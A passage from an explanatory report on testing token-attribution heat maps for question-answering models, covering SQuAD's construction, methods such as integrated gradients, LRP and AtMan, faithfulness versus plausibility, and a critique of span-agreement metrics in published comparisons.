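# Testing token-attribution explanations on question answering: ground truth and measures of faithfulness on SQuAD and similar benchmarks

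## Question answering on SQuAD, token attribution and the meaning of faithfulness

Token attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a language model by giving each token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) a score for how much it contributed to that output. Developers usually show the scores as a heat map, with the highest-scoring words in the strongest colour. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind the methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who wants to rely on a heat map therefore needs a way to test it.

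Many of these tests use question answering. In the extractive form, a model receives a passage and a question and selects a span of words from the passage as its answer. People can also mark the answer in the passage, and the heat map can be checked against the words they mark. How well this check works depends on what the datasets record and on what it means for a heat map to be right.

### The two versions of SQuAD

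The usual dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. These highlighted words are called the answer span. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs.

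The interface disabled copying and pasting and reminded workers to use their own words, so a model usually cannot find the answer by matching the question to an identical sentence. The researchers inspected 192 questions by hand, and each differed in wording or syntax from the sentence that held the answer. In 13.6 percent of them, a reader had to resolve a reference or combine several sentences. This matters for attribution because the answer span marks only the answer, not the other words a reader needs to find it.

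For the development and test questions, at least two more people marked the shortest span that answered the question. They did not always choose the same words, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". The exact boundaries of an answer are therefore partly a matter of judgment, so SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to any one of the marked answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that appear in the marked answer and the share of marked words that appear in the prediction. Both scores ignore articles, so if the prediction is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the marked answer is "monsoon trough", two of the four predicted words are right and none are missing, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the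 test set, people scored 77.0 percent on exact match and 86.8 percent on F1.

The version in common use, SQuAD 1.1, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Every question has an answer in its passage, so a model can do well by picking whichever span looks most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which prevents this by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. The crowdworkers who wrote these questions had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a model could wrongly choose the name of the Act.

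On an unanswerable question, a model earns full marks for abstaining and nothing for any other response. About half of the development and test questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable. People answered the questions in these two sets again, giving 4.8 answers per question on average, and a majority vote determined the human answer. The researchers checked 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. An unanswerable question has no answer span, so an experimenter who uses the span as the ground truth for attribution has to leave these questions out.

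From here on, this report uses an invented example. The passage is "The bridge opened in 1932 and was repainted in 1975." The question is "When did the bridge open?" The answer span is "1932", and "1975" is a wrong answer of the same type.

### Which number a heat map explains

Attribution methods explain a single number, but a question-answering model produces many. The experimenter's choice of which one to explain depends first on the kind of model.

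Span predictors score positions in the passage. In the design of *BERT* (2018), the model reads the question and the passage as one sequence and computes a vector Tᵢ for each token. Training adds two further vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The product S·Tᵢ is the start logit of token i, a raw score for the proposition that the answer begins there, and a softmax over all tokens turns these logits into probabilities:

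P(start at i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The end of the span works the same way with E. A candidate span from i to j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span with j ≥ i. For SQuAD 2.0, the model uses a special token at the front of the input to represent "no answer". It answers only if the best real span's score exceeds that token's score by more than a threshold tuned on the development set. An explanation of an abstention therefore has to account for the difference between these two scores.

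Generative language models write an answer one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens already written. An experimenter can explain one of these tokens or all of them together. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers the question "How high did they climb in 1922?" from a passage on Mount Everest. The model had written "According to the text, the 1922 expedition reached 8," and the paper explains the logit of the next token, "3". A heat map for the first word, "According", would presumably look quite different, because the height of the climb has no bearing on that word. Averaging the heat maps over the whole sentence would mix the two. The "8," was also part of the input by then, so some of the credit for the "3" may go to the model's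 own earlier words and not to the passage.

The choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability also matters, as the bridge example shows. Suppose that the start logit is 4 for "1932" and 1 for "1975", and that every other token has negligible probability. The probability of "1932" is then about 0.95. Suppose also that removing "When" lowers both logits by 2, because "When" makes any date a better candidate. The logit of "1932" falls from 4 to 2, but its probability stays the same because the gap between the two dates is still 3. "When" therefore gets a large score if the logit is explained and a score of zero if the probability is. Suppose that removing "opened" instead lowers only the logit of "1932" by 2. Its probability then drops to about 0.73, so "opened" gets the same score as "When" for the logit, but also gets a score for the probability. Neither result is a mistake,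 because the logit measures support for an answer, while the probability measures support for that answer over its rivals.

With only two candidates, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It does not change how words rank within an example, but it shrinks the scores of confident answers, so they contribute less when raw scores are averaged over a dataset.

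Start and end logits can also yield different heat maps, even for a one-word answer like "1932", because S and E are different vectors. For methods that are linear in the output, such as those based on plain gradients, the scores for the whole span are the sum of the scores for its start and its end. Published comparisons do not always explain the same number for every method. Achtibat and colleagues left out the final softmax for every method in their comparison except AtMan, which requires it.

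### How the methods compute their scores

Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each method requires a choice about what it means for a word to be absent, what to compare the input with, or how to pass credit back through the network, and these choices strongly affect the scores. Below, f(x) is the number being explained and x is the input, in which each token is represented by a vector of numbers called its embedding.

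**Gradient times input** is the cheapest method. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast f changes when the embedding of token i moves slightly, and the score multiplies the two:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The method scores all tokens with one forward and one backward pass through the network. It treats the model as linear around the input, but deep networks are far from linear. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the networks' gradients are also noisy, which makes the heat maps noisy.

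A gradient can also be zero where a word matters a great deal. Take an output that rises one for one with some feature until the feature reaches 1 and is flat from there on, and let the feature stand at 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. **Integrated gradients** deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real one:

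score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a reference of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps (20 in the experiments of Achtibat and colleagues). For text, the reference is typically a sequence of mask or padding tokens. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, report the standing objection that the points on the line between a padding token and "1932" are not the embeddings of any word, so the method averages over inputs that no text could produce.

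**Occlusion** needs no gradients. It removes or masks one token, runs the model again and records the fall:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The bridge example has 15 words, ten in the passage and five in the question, so the method takes 15 extra runs. Its weakness is that it can miss repeated information. If a passage gives the opening date twice, removing either mention may change nothing, in which case both score zero.

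**LIME** and **SHAP** remove many words at a time. LIME masks different words in many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear function that predicts f from which words are present. Each word's score is its coefficient. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original, using a heuristic formula. SHAP instead chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change in f when that word is added to the input, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

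For the passage that gives the date twice, let f be 1 if at least one mention is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever mention is added first raises f by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½, whereas occlusion gave each 0. If f is instead 1 only when two words are both present, occlusion gives each word 1, for a total of twice the output, and the Shapley value of each is again ½.

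Exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the words, which means 32,768 runs for the 15 words of the bridge example. Programs sample subsets instead, but Achtibat and colleagues still left SHAP out of their language-model experiments because of the computation required. The values also depend on whether an "absent" word is replaced with a reference value or averaged over the words that might have stood there given the rest of the sentence. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence are not.

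**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts at the output with a "relevance" equal to the logit and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so in the ideal case the token scores add up to the logit.

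This is simple where a layer computes a weighted sum. It is harder for attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer draws information from the others. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens from two vectors, a query and a key, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies these weights with a third set of vectors, the values. One earlier variant of LRP treated the attention weights as constants, so all relevance flowed through the values and none through the computation of the weights. That is a serious omission in question answering, because this computation is plausibly where the model relates the question to the passage. *AttnLRP* adds rules that pass relevance through the softmax and the multiplications too. A constant term absorbs part of the relevance at the softmax, so the sum of the token scores falls short of the logit by that amount.

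**Attention-based methods** take the attention weights themselves as the evidence. Attention rollout averages the weights over the parallel "heads" of each layer into one matrix Ā, adds the identity matrix I to account for the information that each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

Rₖ = (I + Āₖ) · Rₖ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The result takes little compute to produce, but it does not depend on which output is being explained. In a span predictor, the start logit and the end logit of "1932" would receive the same heat map. A later variant fixes this by weighting the attention matrices by their gradients with respect to the chosen output. It keeps only the positive values, so it cannot show evidence that counted against an answer.

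**AtMan** (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) combines attention with the idea of occlusion. It leaves the text unchanged and reduces the attention that one token receives. In every layer and head, it multiplies the attention scores for that token by 1 − f, with the suppression factor f fixed at 0.9, before the softmax converts the scores into weights. It then measures how much the cross-entropy of the target text rises, which shows how much less probable the answer becomes, averaged over its tokens. With the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the cross-entropy was 1.72 before suppression, and "burgers" was the most influential word, with a score of 14.2. The method needs one forward pass per token and much less memory than computing a gradient.

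Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, which raises negative scores. A score of 5 becomes 0.5, but a score of −5 becomes −0.5, so the token receives more attention than before. Deiseroth and colleagues discuss a different limitation, redundancy, which also affects occlusion. Their remedy is to suppress tokens with similar embeddings together. They developed it mainly for images, where one object covers many patches.

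Whatever the method, the product is a list of numbers. Suppose that two methods, A and B, explain why the same model answered "1932" to the question about the bridge, and that they give these scores (again invented) to the words of the passage:

| Word in the passage | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| opened | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1932 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1975 | 0.10 | 0 |
| all other words | 0 | 0 |

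The words of the question belong to the input as well, and here both methods give them a score of 0.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

One might want two different things from such a table. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called them plausibility and faithfulness, and these names are now standard. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for question answering means how well the high-scoring words match what people regard as the right evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

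An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Ye and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one place. The question was whether two films shared a property, the passage described each as a documentary, and the model correctly answered yes. Integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", as a person would expect. But when the researchers replaced either word or both with "romance", the model still answered yes. The heat map was plausible but misleading about what the answer depended on.

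A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because the sensible-looking heat maps accompany the correct answers, but none of the heat maps would show how the model reached its answer.

They use this to derive rules for testing, two of which apply directly to SQuAD. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human labels of the correct answer, because an explanation has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones. If the model had answered "1975", a faithful heat map would have to show what led to that answer, and the annotation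 "1932" would not help anyone check it.

The same reasoning explains why no dataset can contain the true attribution of a trained model. Suppose two models both answer "1932", but one finds the year that goes with "opened" and the other returns the first year in the passage whenever a question starts with "When". Their correct heat maps differ because the second model doesn't use the word "opened", yet SQuAD has the same entry for both. Annotators wrote that entry without reference to any model, so more annotators would not help. The second model is plausible, since Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence in their SQuAD 2.0 paper that models can do well on SQuAD by matching the type of the answer and the words around it.

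Inspecting a trained model's weights and repeating every step of its calculation does not reveal one true set of attribution scores, because the calculation is not divided into a share for each word. When two words are useless apart and decisive together, occlusion gives each of them the whole credit and the Shapley value gives each of them half, and both describe the same function correctly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to a preference for one set of axioms over another. Jacovi and Goldberg, who approach the problem through testing, make the related observation that heat maps assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and question answering looks like a hard case for it, since "1932" is useful only in combination with "opened" and with the question.

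Some heat maps are still better than others. If a method produces the same heat map after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, it cannot be explaining the model, whichever axioms we choose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this argument, citing earlier experiments. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions and their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

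An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some input. A single counterexample is therefore easy to find and proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They give the example of a method that may be faithful for the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question-answering task. If they are right, good results on film reviews, where much of the testing of attribution methods has been done, are weak evidence that a method is faithful on SQuAD.

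## Agreement with the annotated answer span

The quickest way to test a heat map on SQuAD is to compare it with the annotated answer span. The experimenter turns the span into a mask, with a 1 for every token of the answer and a 0 for every other token. For the question about the bridge, only "1932" gets a 1. A heat map does well if its highest scores, or most of its total score, fall on the tokens with a 1. The test appeals to researchers who want to show that a new attribution method works, because SQuAD already contains the annotation and the comparison needs no extra runs of the model.

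Using the mask as the true attribution assumes that the model relied only on the words of the answer. This is strictly false for almost any question. For example, the year the bridge opened cannot be determined from "1932" alone. The assumption may still be close enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but the result also depends on how the experimenter scores the match between the attribution and the mask.

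### Ways of scoring a heat map against the span

Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies inside the annotated answer span. On the bridge question, Method A gives its highest score to "1932" and gets a 1, while Method B gives its highest score to "opened" and gets a 0. The ranking of the remaining tokens doesn't affect this measure.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets. Let P be the tokens with a positive score and M the tokens of the answer span. Then

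IoU = |P ∩ M| / |P ∪ M|

which equals 1 only if the two sets are the same. Method A gives positive scores to four words, one of which is the answer, so its IoU is 1/4. Method B gives positive scores to three words, again including the answer, so its IoU is 1/3. IoU therefore prefers B, whereas top-1 accuracy prefers A. The whole difference in IoU comes from "1975", which has a score of 0.10 under A and 0 under B.

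A score of 0.01 counts as much towards IoU as a score of 0.50. Experimenters can avoid this by ignoring scores below some cut-off, but then the cut-off affects the outcome. If only scores above 0.2 count, A keeps "opened" and "1932" and its IoU rises to 1/2. B keeps all three of its words and stays at 1/3, so A now has the higher IoU.

Average precision uses the whole ranking of tokens, from the highest score to the lowest. Precision at a given rank is the share of the tokens up to and including that rank that belong to the span. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a span token appears. If a two-token span has its tokens at ranks 1 and 4, these values are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. In the bridge example, "1932" is at rank 1 for A and rank 2 for B, so the average precision is 1 for A and 1/2 for B.

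Average precision is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this area to compare attribution methods on SQuAD 2.0. The area depends only on the order of the tokens, so a heat map that scores the answer tokens slightly above the rest gets the same result as one that scores them far above.

To take the size of the scores into account, one can calculate the share of the total that falls on the span. With sᵢ for the score of token i and mᵢ for its value in the mask, this is

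share = Σᵢ sᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

The five results for the bridge example are:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, all positive scores | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| IoU, scores above 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1/2 |
| Share of the total score | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The uncertain boundaries of the span also affect these measures. Suppose a heat map marks the words "movement of the monsoon trough" and the mask contains only "monsoon trough". The IoU is 2/5, even though another annotator chose the same five words as the heat map. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored model answers by taking the highest F1 over all the annotated answers, and an experimenter can similarly compare a heat map with each annotator's mask and take the highest score.

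Human annotators do not agree perfectly, so their average IoU with each other is below 1. On the SQuAD test set, humans score 77.0 percent for exact match and 86.8 percent for F1. Since IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1) for any two spans, these scores imply an average IoU between 0.83 and 0.87, ignoring articles and punctuation. A heat map with an IoU of about 0.85 therefore agrees with the annotation roughly as well as a second annotator does. Above that level, differences between methods may depend more on where annotators choose to end a phrase than on the model.

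### Results for models that write their answers

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on SQuAD with GPT-J, a generative language model with six billion parameters. The prompt contained the passage, the question and a cue for the answer, in that order. When the target answer had several tokens, the researchers averaged each method's scores across the answer's tokens.

They report "mean average precision", where the precision for a single question is the share of the total score that falls on the answer, as in the last row of the table above. They do not compute it from a ranking. The average passage had 152.7 tokens and the average answer 3.4, so a heat map with equal scores for every token would reach about 2 percent. AtMan reached 73.7 percent. A method that combines attention weights with gradients and LRP reached 72.7, gradient times input 51.7 and integrated gradients 49.5. An adapted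 version of attention rollout, which the researchers tried separately, reached 23.1.

AtMan leads its nearest rival by only one point on average, so the paper's claim that it thoroughly outperforms the earlier methods seems too strong. Its lead is larger in the interquartile mean (81.8 against 77.5), which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Poor results on a minority of questions therefore seem to lower AtMan's average more than its rival's.

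The recall figures are less useful. Deiseroth and colleagues divide all scores by the highest score in the heat map and average the results over the answer's tokens. For a one-token answer, recall is therefore 1 whenever that token has the highest score, no matter how much of the total score falls on other tokens. The interquartile mean was 98.6 percent for integrated gradients and 100 percent for the other three main methods, so recall hardly distinguishes them. The researchers attribute the high values partly to the short answers.

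The AtMan paper also shows a passage with three questions. AtMan's heat map recovered the whole answer to one, part of the answer to another and none of the answer to the third. For the third, the paper says the highlighted words at least seem related to the answer. If the model did use those words, the heat map was right and the annotated span was the wrong ground truth, but the precision for that question is low either way.

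Achtibat and colleagues ran a broader comparison on SQuAD 2.0, using two models that generate their answers. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing layer sends each token to a few of several parallel subnetworks. Flan-T5-XL has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Because SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions and both models make mistakes, they kept only the questions each model answered correctly.

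Flan-T5-XL usually gives the answer directly, so Achtibat and colleagues explained only the first token of its output. Mixtral writes full sentences, so they located the answer's tokens within the sentence, computed a heat map for each and added the heat maps together. They also used a subset of the data to tune the settings of AtMan, the rollout methods and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

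In the results below, Grad-CAM weights the last attention map by its gradient, and CP-LRP is the earlier variant of LRP that treats attention weights as constants.

| Method | Mixtral 8x7b, top-1 | Mixtral 8x7b, IoU | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 | Flan-T5-XL, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
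| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP has the highest top-1 accuracy on Mixtral, 0.96 against 0.86 for AtMan, but AtMan has the higher IoU, 0.83 against 0.72. AtMan tends to produce sparse heat maps, which helps because every word outside the answer with a positive score lowers IoU. Gradient-weighted rollout nearly always gives its top score to a token in the answer, but it has a low IoU. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to background noise, meaning scores spread over the rest of the text.

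On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP ties with gradient-weighted rollout on top-1 accuracy and scores 0.01 higher than CP-LRP on IoU. The paper gives error margins for its deletion tests but none for these SQuAD figures, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Explaining only the first token creates another difficulty for IoU, because the mask covers the whole answer. One of the paper's examples is the question of how many tons of dust the wind blows out of the Sahara each year. The answer is "182 million", and the model's first output token is "18". A faithful heat map for "18" need not highlight "million", but the mask includes it.

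It is also unclear how Achtibat and colleagues calculated IoU. They describe it as the overlap between "the positive attribution values" and the mask. The appendix on the experiment gives the prompts and the choice of output tokens, but no formula or cut-off.

The IoU values reported for random scores, 0.09 and 0.08, seem too high if every positive score counts equally. A random heat map has its top token in the answer with probability q, the answer's share of the tokens, so the top-1 accuracy of 0.03 suggests that q is about 0.03. If half of the random scores are positive, IoU should be about q / (1 + q), which is also close to 0.03. The calculation therefore probably included a cut-off or a weighting that the paper does not describe. Since a cut-off alone reversed the order of A and B in the bridge example, AtMan's lead over AttnLRP on Mixtral is hard to interpret.

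### Comparing the heat map with the model's own answer

When a model gives a wrong answer, the annotated span is a poor guide to what a faithful heat map should highlight. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, partly avoid this problem by also comparing their heat maps with the span the model predicted. Their method, DynamicLRP, applies LRP's rules to single operations, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, to make LRP work on new kinds of network without special code for each.

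They explained the answers of RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, both fine-tuned to predict the start and end of the answer. From the 5,928 answerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 validation set, they left out those with inputs of more than 512 tokens and those where the predicted start came after the predicted end. This left more than 5,800 questions for each model, so most wrong answers stayed in the test.

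| Top-1 accuracy | RoBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Against the annotated span | 93.70% | 95.06% |
| Against the predicted span | 97.47% | 98.64% |

The figures are higher for the predicted span, as one would hope, because an explanation should follow the model's answer when the model and the annotators disagree. They show little beyond this, because the two versions of the test often give the same result. RoBERTa's predictions matched the annotation exactly 82.29 percent of the time, and many of the others presumably overlapped with it.

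Lee and Millan Arias also looked at the two highest-scoring tokens, because these models produce two main signals, one for the start and one for the end. The accuracy of these two tokens against the predicted span was 96.22 percent for RoBERTa-large and 94.73 percent for Flan-T5-large. When only the exact start and end tokens counted as hits, accuracy fell to 88.95 and 85.64 percent. The top two tokens therefore sometimes fell within the predicted span without marking both of its boundaries.

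The paper calls these results evidence of faithfulness, but it gives no score for random values, gradients or any other method on the same SQuAD models. It compares DynamicLRP directly with other methods only on images. For text, it quotes the top-1 accuracy of 0.94 and the IoU of 0.84 that Achtibat and colleagues found for AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL. That model is larger and generates its answers, and the earlier experiment excluded all wrong answers. IoU is also defined differently, since Lee and Millan Arias compare only two tokens with the predicted span. The results show that DynamicLRP usually finds the answer, but they don't show whether it does better than AttnLRP on question answering.

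### Why a high score may explain little

Achtibat and colleagues more cautiously present their own SQuAD test as a measure of plausibility and concede that its underlying assumption is "not entirely accurate but sufficient for identifying a trend". Elsewhere they write that a model attends to many tokens to reach its conclusion, so an attribution that reflects its behaviour will highlight more than the answer.

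In the Sahara example, AttnLRP gave its highest score to "18", but it also gave positive and negative scores to other figures in the passage, such as 27.7 and 132. The researchers conjecture that these contrasts reflect the model's reasoning, because it has to separate the dust that leaves the Sahara from the dust that falls elsewhere. If they are right, the extra scores belong in a faithful explanation, but each extra token with a positive score lowers a plain IoU.

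The remaining objections follow from how the test works, and none of the three studies tests them. The most serious is that a trivial program could get an almost perfect result by searching the passage for the exact string the model gave as its answer, then giving the words in that string a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. On questions that the model answers correctly, the program's top-1 accuracy and IoU would both be close to 1. It would go wrong only where the string occurs more than once in the passage or where the model words the answer differently from the passage. It would probably beat every method in the table for Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL.

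Yet the program does not use the model's internal computation, so it produces the same heat map for a model that finds the year that goes with "opened" and for one that returns the first year in the passage. Using the predicted span as the mask is worse, because a program that highlights the prediction then matches the mask every time, even when the model's answer is wrong.

AttnLRP and AtMan may do more than match strings, since both calculate their scores from the model. A model that copies "1932" from the passage depends on that word, and a faithful heat map should show this. But anyone who sees the answer and the passage can already guess that the model copied the word. They are more likely to want to know why it copied "1932" and not "1975", and the evidence for that is in the word "opened" and in the question, which are both outside the mask.

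In another example from Achtibat and colleagues, Mixtral correctly answered "France" when asked in what country Normandy is located. CP-LRP gave its highest score to "Normandy" and AttnLRP gave its highest score to "France", which the researchers count in AttnLRP's favour. But a model that uses the passage has to find Normandy to return the right country, so CP-LRP was not obviously wrong, and the mask cannot show which word influenced Mixtral's answer more. (Mixtral may also have been able to answer without the passage, a complication that belongs with the deletion tests.)

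Span predictors raise a different concern. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) points out that a text classifier predicts from one global representation of the input, whereas a span predictor has to consider every token. In BERT, the start logit of "1932" comes from the vector Tᵢ at that word's position, so any method that works backward from this logit starts at the answer token. Part of the vector comes directly from the token's own embedding, because each layer adds its output to its input. The word "opened" can influence the logit only through attention.

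This favors the answer token. A method that stopped at the last layer and assigned the whole logit to the position it came from would have perfect top-1 accuracy. It would also rank "1975" first when explaining that token's start logit, even though the model rejected that answer. The 97.47 percent for RoBERTa-large may therefore be due in large part to the model's design. One could check this by explaining the start logits of rejected words and counting how often each word ranks first in its own heat map. If this nearly always happens, the original figure is a poor measure of whether the method found the evidence.

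Mixtral has no such shortcut, because it predicts each word of the answer from the position of the last token so far. Information about "France" must reach that position from the passage, and an attribution method has to trace it back to its source. High scores on Mixtral are therefore more impressive than the same scores on a span predictor, although the string-matching program would score well on both.

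The choice of questions is also a problem. Achtibat and colleagues excluded wrong answers, Lee and Millan Arias excluded unanswerable questions, and Deiseroth and colleagues used the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer. Excluding wrong answers makes sense if the annotated span is the mask. But developers often want explanations because a model has made a mistake, and a method that works on correct answers may not work on wrong ones.

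Span masks cannot test explanations of abstentions, even when the predicted span is used as the mask. If only correct answers are kept, each model is tested on its own selection of questions, which could partly explain a difference between the Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL columns.

### What the test can still detect

Span masks are useful mainly because a low score against them can reveal a poor attribution method. When a model copies a name or number from the passage that it could not have known otherwise, the answer words must have contributed to its output, so a method that ranks those words no better than chance has failed an easy test.

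By this standard, some methods clearly failed in the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues. Attention rollout had a top-1 accuracy of 0.05 on Mixtral and 0.02 on Flan-T5-XL, against 0.03 for random scores. SmoothGrad was close to chance on Flan-T5-XL. Integrated gradients reached 0.68 on Mixtral but only 0.10 on Flan-T5-XL, so a method that does well on one model may do poorly on another. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to judge a method for a given model and task. These results required only an existing dataset and the heat maps.

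A low score may reflect a fault in the implementation rather than in the attribution method. Achtibat and colleagues thought the heat maps from gradient times input and Grad-CAM on Flan-T5-XL looked as if high and low scores had been swapped. Reversing the signs on a subset of the examples brought no improvement, so they kept the original definitions. They also ran the models at reduced numerical precision, with Mixtral's weights compressed to four bits, and they list the effect of such compression on attribution as an open question. These conditions may have contributed to some of the weak results.

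The test is probably most useful for comparing versions of one method on one model. Achtibat and colleagues began with CP-LRP on Mixtral and replaced its rules with those of AttnLRP, one type of layer at a time. Top-1 accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with new rules for the feed-forward layers, and to 0.96 with a new rule for the routing layers. IoU rose from 0.40 to 0.72 over the same steps. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only the standard attention layers, the change was much smaller, from 0.90 to 0.94.

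The string-matching objection is weaker here because each step changes only the rules for passing relevance back through the model. The gains are also larger on the model with more components that CP-LRP handles poorly, which is decent evidence that CP-LRP was failing to trace relevance to the answer in those layers. The gains alone do not prove that the final heat maps are faithful, since they could also come from rules that favour copied words over the words that led the model to them.

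## Agreement with evidence marked by people or by other models

Several datasets mark the evidence for an answer, which researchers call a rationale, as well as the answer span. For the bridge question, a sensible rationale in the passage would be "bridge", "opened" and "1932". Method B's heat map matches this rationale better than Method A's, since B puts its whole score on these three words and A puts 0.90 of its score there. When only the answer counted, A did better, with 0.50 to B's 0.30.

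### Evidence marked by the sentence

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Crowdworkers marked the "supporting facts", the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The answer is a title, but the evidence is the two starting dates, so a mask of the answer span would contain neither date.

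*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes a version of the dataset in which the model receives ten articles, two with the supporting facts and eight distractors. An experimenter can therefore check whether a heat map picks out the right articles. For a finer comparison, the experimenter has to combine the token scores into one score per sentence. Adding them favours long sentences, while averaging favours short sentences with one strong word.

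Supporting facts are whole sentences, so they do not show which words within a sentence are evidence. The bridge passage is one sentence, so "1975" would count as evidence and every heat map would score perfectly on the passage. A match also does not show that the model used the evidence, as the HotpotQA question about two documentaries illustrated.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales, including two for question answering. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so its answers are not spans of the passage. The passages average 3,583 tokens. MultiRC has shorter passages, averaging 303 tokens, and its questions depend on several sentences and can have several correct answers. ERASER turns each candidate answer into a separate true-or-false judgment, but the rationale belongs to the question and is therefore the same for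 every candidate (*FiD-Ex*, 2020).

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If annotators agree on a share p of the tokens and chance alone would give a share c, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

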